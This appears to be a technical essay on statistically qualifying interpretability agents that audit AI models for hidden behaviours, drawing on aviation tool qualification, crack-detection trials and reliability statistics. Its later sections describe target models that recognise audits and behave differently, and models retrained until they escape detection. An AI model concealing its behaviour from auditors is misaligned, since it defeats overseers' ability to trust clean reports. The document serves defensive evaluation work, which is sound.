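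When a combination gives a clean report, the developer most needs to know how often all its members miss the same behaviour. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls this rate β and shows that no method that selects one of the members' answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. The average correlation between pairs of members doesn't determine β. Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Seventeen failures are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but a developer who relied on that prediction would have underestimated the risk by more than half.

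Even if β is low, a panel of models may fail to select the right answers its members give. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Pooling all the models' answers would have kept nearly all the right ones, but also many wrong ones. An interpretability team is better placed than the legal panel to pick out the right ones if it can test each candidate finding on the target.

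None of these studies used interpretability agents, whose errors might be more or less correlated than those of judges. The agents' experiments could expose mistakes that judges never get to check, or the agents could all start from the same plausible hypotheses. A developer has to measure the correlation on model organisms.

### Dissimilar tools in aviation

Section 11.5 of DO-330 gives the use of dissimilar tools as an example of an alternative method for tool qualification, but doesn't define how much credit their use should receive. The Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS) discussed the question and later published a summary for information only. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) reports that opinions in the group differed so much that it withdrew an earlier proposal for a paper. Pothon's analysis is a personal view, and certification authorities may disagree with it.

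Pothon counts two tools as dissimilar only if they meet the same operational requirements and their developers have taken measures to keep them from making the same error, such as having separate teams build them or using different technical approaches. The tools must not share components such as libraries or be able to alter each other's output. Ten runs of one agent would fail this test. Two agents built on different companies' models might also fail if they used the same experiment scripts, and the measured correlations would make it hard to argue that their models don't share errors.

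If the tools pass, the credit depends on their use:

- A tool that can only miss errors needs TQL-5, and a second tool doesn't change that. At least one of the two has to qualify, because unqualified tools earn no credit however many there are. Pothon writes this as "n x 0 = 0".
- A verification tool that also justifies dropping another check normally needs TQL-4 on the two most critical software levels. Pothon thinks that two dissimilar tools, each qualified at TQL-5, might replace it.
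- For code generators, a user could compare the output of two tools. But two matching programs can both violate the requirements, so the comparison alone doesn't verify either.

The possible reduction from TQL-4 to TQL-5 would help a developer who wants a clean report to replace a round of adversarial testing, because the agent's model provider may not share the development data that TQL-4 requires. The developer would first have to show that the two agents are dissimilar, and this is more likely to succeed if they use different technical approaches than if they are two language models with different names.

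Aircraft designers can sometimes lower the required rigour of two independent onboard systems by one level each. Pothon argues that tool users can't simply copy this rule, because a tool isn't part of the aircraft and its errors reach the software in a different way. Pothon considers the benefits of dissimilar tools "generally very low".

### Qualifying the ensemble

Combining runs makes the findings more consistent, but it doesn't remove errors that the runs or models share. It also creates a new tool, so if users rely on the combined finding, the developer has to freeze and test the whole ensemble, including the number of runs, the rule for combining them and any model that weighs the reports. That model's prompt and the order in which it receives the reports also belong on the configuration list. An ensemble of three hosted models changes whenever any of the three providers updates or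 retires one.

If the developer pins seeds, each run needs a different seed, because ten runs with the same seed on a deterministic server would produce the same report ten times.

The developer should choose the rule for combining outputs before the final test, using cases that are not in that test. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of cases with trusted answers to measure shared errors and choose a voting method, because no single method worked best for every pattern of errors.

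Each case in that test then counts once, however many runs contributed to it. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 cases, with ten votes on each, and compared two kinds of response. They found a statistically significant difference in 79% of the sets when they treated the votes as 1,000 separate observations, but in only 52% when they treated each case as one observation.

The pass mark also applies to the ensemble's findings, not to those of its members, so testing takes a lot of agent time. If each case needs ten runs of three to eight hours, as in Anthropic's experiment, a test on 100 cases would take 3,000 to 8,000 hours, plus the time for the model that weighs the reports.

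## Setting a statistical acceptance test

After testing a single agent or an ensemble, a developer has to accept or reject it. The acceptance criterion, set before the test, specifies a minimum success rate and the confidence with which the test must show it, such as "finds the hidden behaviour in at least 90% of cases, with 95% confidence". This criterion limits errors instead of requiring identical output from every run.

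### Twenty-nine successes in a row

Suppose an agent has probability p of succeeding on a case drawn at random from those it is meant to handle. This probability reflects both which case is drawn and what the agent samples on that run. If the developer draws n cases independently and runs the agent once on each, with a new seed each time, the probability that it succeeds on all of them is p^n.

An agent with a success rate of exactly 90% therefore passes with probability 0.9^n, and a worse agent passes less often. To keep this risk at 5% or less, the developer needs

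n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) = 28.4

A tool that succeeds in all 29 test cases has a success rate of at least 90%, with 95% confidence. The other rows of the table come from the same calculation. For high required success rates, the number of cases needed is about three divided by the permitted failure rate.

| Success rate to be shown | Cases needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| 70% | 9 |
| 90% | 29 |
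| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

At 95% confidence, an agent below the required standard would pass the test at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the standard.

Tool qualification aims for at least as much confidence in the tool as in the process it replaces, and this suggests which row to use. If human testers find 70% of hidden behaviours, an agent that replaces them needs to show 70%, which takes only nine cases. But the developer would first have to measure the human testers on enough similar cases to trust the 70%.

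### How engineers qualify inspectors whose results vary

Engineers already use this test for human inspectors. In non-destructive testing, inspectors look for cracks and other flaws in a part without damaging it, for instance with ultrasound or a fluorescent dye. Two inspectors can disagree about the same part, and one inspector can miss a crack one day and find it the next. According to the British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing's *2022 Technique Validation and Standards Workshop Report* (2022), in 1972, in the US aerospace industry, Ward Rummel developed the idea of measuring the probability of detection. The usual aerospace requirement is now a 90% probability of detection with 95% confidence.

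NASA relies on such inspections to keep cracks from causing catastrophic failures in crewed spacecraft. *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Forsyth, Suits and colleagues, 2023) explains that NASA deals with differences between inspectors by dividing inspections into two classes. For standard techniques, NASA publishes the flaw sizes that engineers may assume an inspector will find. Anyone who needs to find smaller flaws has to demonstrate that they can. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplest demonstration, in which one inspector using one method examines at least 29 specimens with flaws of the target size. *Directed Design of Experiments for Validating Probability of Detection Capability* (Generazio) traces the acceptance of the 29-out-of-29 rule to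 work from 1976 and 1982.

The main guide to larger trials is MIL-HDBK-1823A, the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009). Its method estimates how the probability of detection rises with the size of the flaw. A common form of the curve is

ln(POD / (1 − POD)) = β₀ + β₁ ln(a)

where a is the size of the flaw, POD is the probability of detecting it, and the analyst fits β₀ and β₁ to the results. The curve and its confidence limit then give the size at which the inspection reaches 90% detection with 95% confidence. According to AFGROW, a reference site on crack growth in aircraft, the Air Force prefers the full curve because it is more useful, while NASA has used the fixed-size test to qualify vendors.

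If inspectors report only "flaw" or "no flaw", the Department of Defense recommends at least 60 flawed sites and at least three times as many unflawed ones. Most of its other advice would suit an interpretability agent with few changes:

- The organisers choose several inspectors at random from everyone eligible. Testing only the best inspector is unacceptable, much as it would be to test only the best seed.
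- Inspectors must not become familiar with the specimens. A language model could do so by reading about the test cases during its training.
- The procedure, software and decision thresholds are those of everyday work, and nobody tunes them to get a high score.
- The purpose is not to find the smallest crack the system can detect but "to determine the largest crack the system can miss".

Koshti and colleagues developed a method that uses fewer than 29 flawed specimens, but it requires an instrument whose signal gets stronger as the flaw gets larger. An agent that only reports whether it found something doesn't produce such a signal.

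### Rejecting good tools and accepting bad ones

The 29-case test often rejects tools that are better than required. An agent with a 99% success rate passes only 75% of the time (0.99^29), and one with a 95% success rate passes only 23% of the time.

A developer can reduce this risk by using more cases and allowing some misses. The calculation then needs an exact confidence limit. If the agent succeeds on x of n cases, the lower limit is the success rate p at which x or more successes would occur just 5% of the time:

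Σ C(n,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) = 0.05

The sum runs over every k from x to n. In Generazio's example of 59 successes in 61, the limit from printed statistical tables is 0.897, which Generazio rounds to 0.9. A direct calculation gives 0.9003, so the result just passes.

Each row of the next table is a test that shows 90% success with 95% confidence.

| Cases | Misses allowed | 90% agent passes | 95% agent passes | 99% agent passes |
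|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 5% | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 5% | 41% | 98% |
| 76 | 3 | 5% | 47% | 99% |

The developer has to choose the row before the test. Suppose a team starts with 29 cases, continues to 46 if the agent doesn't pass, and then to 61. An agent with a 90% success rate would have three chances to pass and would pass about 9% of the time.

Repeating the whole test is worse, because with five attempts on new cases the same agent passes at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.047)^5, or 21%. The nuclear industry faces this problem in practice. It has required inspectors to pass ultrasonic performance tests since May 2000, and EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, reports that the pass rate for experienced, certified inspectors is rarely above 50% on the first attempt and that many attempts may be necessary. Some of those who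 eventually pass will have done so through luck rather than improvement.

A developer who wants to allow five attempts can keep the total risk just below 5% by requiring 44 successes in 44 cases on each attempt. When a system fails, the Department of Defense also expects the contractor to look for the cause and submit a new test plan instead of just trying again. For an agent, every attempt belongs in the qualification record, including those made with prompts the developer later discarded.

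### Separate limits for misses and false alarms

The test needs a second set of cases with nothing to find and an upper limit on false alarms. If scoring counts only whether an agent raised an alarm, one that accuses every model of hiding something will be credited with finding the hidden behaviour in all 29 cases. Koshti and colleagues make the same point about an inspector who calls every site flawed.

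The same calculation, with successes and errors swapped, gives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. In a Department of Defense example, an inspector raises no false alarms at 150 unflawed sites. The Department recommends reporting a rate of 0.46% instead of zero, because an inspector with that rate would get through 150 sites without a false alarm half the time. The upper limit for this inspector at 95% confidence is 2.0%. With five false alarms in 200 cases, it is 5.2%.

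The Department of Defense asks for at least 100 unflawed sites if the false-call rate has to be below 1%. Koshti and colleagues point out that it gives no confidence level for this example. Finding no false calls at 100 sites shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 sites with no false calls.

Two zero-failure tests together reject even more good agents than one. If a developer uses 29 models with hidden behaviours and 87 without, an agent that is right 99% of the time on both kinds has only a 31% chance of making no mistakes on all 116. Allowing a few errors of each kind is therefore more practical.

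Unflawed cases are also harder to obtain than in metalwork. A developer can use an ordinary model that was not trained to have any hidden behaviour, but nobody can prove that it has none. If the agent reports something unexpected, the report may be true, so Generazio's advice to investigate the cause of any false call before accepting it is especially useful here.

Even with both limits, a user can't tell directly from the test how likely a particular report is to be wrong. In the Department of Defense's example, an inspection is right 90% of the time on both flawed and sound parts, and 30 parts in 10,000 are flawed. It flags 27 of the flawed parts but also 997 sound ones, so fewer than 3% of its alarms are real. Only 3 of the 8,976 parts it passes are flawed, but flaws are so rare that even tossing a coin would leave only 0.3% of the passed parts flawed.

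If half of all target models had a hidden behaviour, one in ten clean reports from an equally good agent would be wrong. Nobody knows the true proportion for advanced models. A safety case can therefore include how often the agent finds a hidden behaviour that exists, but estimating the probability that a model with a clean report is safe requires an assumption about how common such behaviours are.

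### Why ten runs on one case are not ten cases

Running an agent ten times on each of 30 model organisms still samples only 30 model organisms. A developer may want to count 300 results because model organisms are hard to build and an agent is relatively easy to run. The Department of Defense describes a similar misconception about inspections. If someone draws one apple from a barrel to estimate the proportion that are red, and an inspector calls it red, they learn nothing more about the barrel when four more inspectors agree.

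The formula for the effective number of votes in a panel also gives the size of the error. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, ten runs on one case count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8 independent results, so ten runs on each of 30 cases count as about 55. If every run succeeds, a developer who treats all 300 runs as separate cases will claim a success rate of at least 99%. Counting 55 results gives 94.7%, and counting each case once gives 90.5%.

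The last figure is the safest, because the developer can't estimate the correlation from a test without failures. The developer would have to take it from earlier tests, and it may differ for the new cases.

Counting related cases as independent can overstate the success rate a test demonstrates. The 56 models in AuditBench, for example, share 14 hidden behaviours. An agent that succeeded on all 56 would demonstrate, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least about 95% if the models counted as independent, but only about 81% if each behaviour counted once.

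Generazio lists four conditions for the binomial formula behind these tests: a fixed number of trials, independent results, two possible outcomes, and the same probability of success each time. Selecting test cases at random meets the last condition even though cases differ in difficulty, because before a case is drawn, its chance of success is the average over all the cases that might come up. If the developer picks the cases by hand, the zero-failure rule still gives a valid limit for the average success rate on that list, but doesn't cover any case outside it.

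### Sampling until the estimate is precise

In *SafeLLM4SE* (September 2026), Ortin recommends starting with a minimum number of runs and continuing until the confidence interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. Tools whose results vary more therefore need more runs.

Ortin tried this on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Each run covered all 164, and sampling stopped once there were at least 30 runs and the 95% interval for the average score was no wider than one percentage point. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite needed the minimum of 30 runs and scored 93.4% (interval 92.9% to 93.8%). A small Qwen model needed 67 runs and scored 82.4% (interval 81.9% to 82.9%).

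Ortin states that these intervals cover only repeated runs on the same 164 problems. They are far too narrow for someone who will give the model new problems. Gemini's score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, which implies that about a third of the variance in individual results came from differences between runs and the rest from differences between problems. If the 164 problems were a random sample of those in future use, the margin of error would be roughly ±3 points rather than ±0.4, and no number of reruns would reduce it much.

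A developer who uses this method to qualify a tool has to add a pass mark, because Ortin provides evidence for comparing tools and deliberately sets no single decision rule. For pass-or-fail results, Ortin uses the Wilson interval, which is a good approximation for reporting but slightly lenient for acceptance. With a one-sided Wilson limit, 25 successes in 25 cases would be enough to show a 90% success rate, but an agent whose true rate is exactly 90% would pass 7% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Ortin also recommends that researchers assess the stopping rule together with the interval, because a rule that depends on the results can make the stated confidence wrong. It is simpler to fix the number of cases for the final test and use adaptive sampling during development.

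### Whether the standards leave room for an error rate

Neither DO-330 nor ISO 26262 contains a statistical criterion like this one, but an applicant can propose one under either. The easiest way under DO-330 is to include it in the tool operational requirements at TQL-5. These requirements have to be verifiable, and "reports the hidden behaviour in at least 90% of cases of the listed kinds" is verifiable if the document also states the confidence level, the source of the cases and the scoring rule. The applicant could also present the statistical test as an alternative method under section 11.5. Either way, the applicant needs the certification authority's agreement and should ask for it before testing begins.

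The authority may well be sceptical of a statistical acceptance test. DO-178C gives no guidance on using reliability models to earn credit for airborne software, because its committee did not think the methods available at the time gave trustworthy results. The committee's concern was with predicted failure rates for software on the aircraft, not the detection rate of a tool on the ground, but the authority will probably cite it anyway.

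Under ISO 26262, engineers can validate the tool against requirements that include a detection rate. Even if the criterion allows two misses in 61 cases, they must explain both, consider the consequences and say how users could avoid or detect such errors. Saying how is difficult when the tool is an interpretability agent, because a report that misses a behaviour looks like any other clean report.

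### Error rates too low to test

A success rate of 90% is modest for a safety argument, and the number of test cases needed rises quickly for higher rates. Two papers from 1993 showed how severe this problem is for aircraft software, where the target for the worst failures is about one per billion hours. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that no practical amount of testing could show such a rate. By the zero-failure rule, showing it would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. They also rejected multiplying the failure rates of separately written versions, because nobody can show that the versions fail independently.

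Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked whether other kinds of evidence could close the gap. They showed that if someone with no prior belief about a program watches it run for some period without failing, they should give it only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. Good development practice and experience with similar products can raise confidence, but not by the many orders of magnitude required.

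An interpretability agent doesn't need an error rate as low as one in a billion, but showing even 99.9% reliability would require 2,995 independent model organisms, over 50 times as many as AuditBench contains. At three to eight hours per investigation, as in Anthropic's 2025 experiment, a single run on each would take about 9,000 to 24,000 hours of agent time. Running agents in parallel would shorten the wait, but nobody has thousands of independently designed hidden behaviours. For now, feasible tests can support claims of around 90% to 95% reliability, and perhaps 99% for simple behaviours that a program can generate in large numbers, such as the car-buying rules.

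### Whether model organisms stand for real models

A test's results describe only the population its cases came from, however many cases it includes. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers who test interpretability tools on model organisms implicitly assume these represent deployed models well enough for the findings to generalise. Two studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt that assumption.

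In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to have one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, including imitation of example conversations, training on documents that describe the habit, and training on pairs of better and worse answers. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, then tried four interpretability tools on them.

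The results varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods changed with the habit, the tool and the underlying model. The order of the training examples made little difference, so the variation was not just training noise. The hardest models to interpret included those that had learned the habit during a normal training stage, which is closer to how a real model might acquire one.

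The largest drop came from distillation, in which a new model is trained on the outputs of one that already has the habit. An automated investigator using a tool that answers questions about a model's activations identified the habit 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in distilled ones. A developer could therefore more than double such a tool's measured success rate by testing it on directly trained models instead of distilled ones.

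This also makes it harder to copy the crack-size curve. The natural equivalent of a crack's size is how often the target shows the behaviour, but Szablewski and colleagues held that constant and the detection rate still changed. Their models had only about a billion weights and their investigator was simpler than a full agent, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems.

Wang and colleagues looked for properties of the model organisms that might explain such differences. They trained medical models with biases about a patient's sex, age or race, and had an auditing agent investigate the 163 models that had learned their bias well enough. The agent recovered the racial bias most easily and the age bias least. Interpretability tools revealed more about the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about the sex bias in models that had kept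 more of their conversational ability.

So a more realistic test case can be easier or harder to interpret. These are correlations, and the researchers do not claim that realism causes the difference. But as long as a developer can't predict the direction of the difference, they can't simply subtract a safety margin from the result on model organisms.

Pooling different kinds of model organism doesn't solve this either. In a Department of Defense example based on inspections of four engine disks, the pooled data put the crack size for 90% detection with 95% confidence at 3.4 millimetres, but the average detection curve did not represent any of the four disks. When the analysis allowed for differences between disks, the figure rose to 20 millimetres. The average was the same in both analyses, but the larger figure accounted for how far the next disk might be from that average, not just how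 well the inspectors knew it. Someone who relies on an agent's report about one new model needs the same allowance, because that model may differ from the average too.

### Targets that conceal their workings

Unlike a crack under inspection, a target model may behave differently when it recognises an audit, and Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised one without saying so. A detection rate measured on models that don't react to the agent is therefore weak evidence of the rate on a model that does.

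Selection can cause the same problem without any concealment by the target. Suppose a developer trains a model, runs an agent with a 90% detection rate, and retrains the model whenever the agent finds a hidden behaviour. If retraining never removes the behaviour and each new version has an independent 10% chance of escaping detection, the developer has a 52% chance of getting a clean report within seven attempts. The agent would be working as it did in its acceptance test, but its 90% detection rate applies to models chosen without regard to its reports, and this developer keeps retraining until the agent misses the behaviour. Training the target directly against the agent's findings would be worse, because it would favour behaviours that the agent can't detect.

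### Harder cases, narrower claims and checks in use

One reply is to make the test cases harder than those the developer expects to meet. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing across many training methods and including distilled models, which are cheap to make and difficult to interpret. A developer can also pay an independent team to build model organisms that the agent will probably miss, and then require the agent to pass on the hardest class instead of on average. This takes at least 29 cases per class, or 145 for five classes. If the agent passes, it probably does better still on ordinary cases. But the team can only build the hardest cases it can devise, and a more capable target model might hide a behaviour in ways nobody has thought of.

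The developer can also respond by claiming only that the agent finds at least 90% of behaviours of certain kinds, in models of a certain size, if the behaviours arose through one of the tested training methods and nobody used the agent's reports to train or select the model. Test results can support this claim, and the developer can control the last condition. The claim helps only if the safety case establishes by other means that the target model falls within these limits. A user who already knew which kinds of hidden behaviour a model could have would need the agent less.

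The developer can also keep testing after acceptance. The Department of Defense expects a written plan for periodic checks, with control charts that show whether the inspection process is drifting. For an agent, the developer could mix unmarked model organisms in with the real targets and record how many the agent catches. Suppose the rule is to suspend the agent after four or more misses in 20 such cases. An agent that still catches 95% of them on average would trigger the rule in less than 2% of such sets, while one that had fallen to 70% would trigger it in 89%. The rule would usually catch a large decline after an unannounced change to a hosted model, but would often miss a small one.

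These planted cases are still model organisms, so they can show that the agent performs as well as it did in the acceptance test, but not that the test was realistic. To check whether it was, the developer needs hidden behaviours that arose naturally and were later confirmed by other means. Each one that the agent missed is worth adding to the test set, but the developer learns of it only after someone has relied on the clean report.
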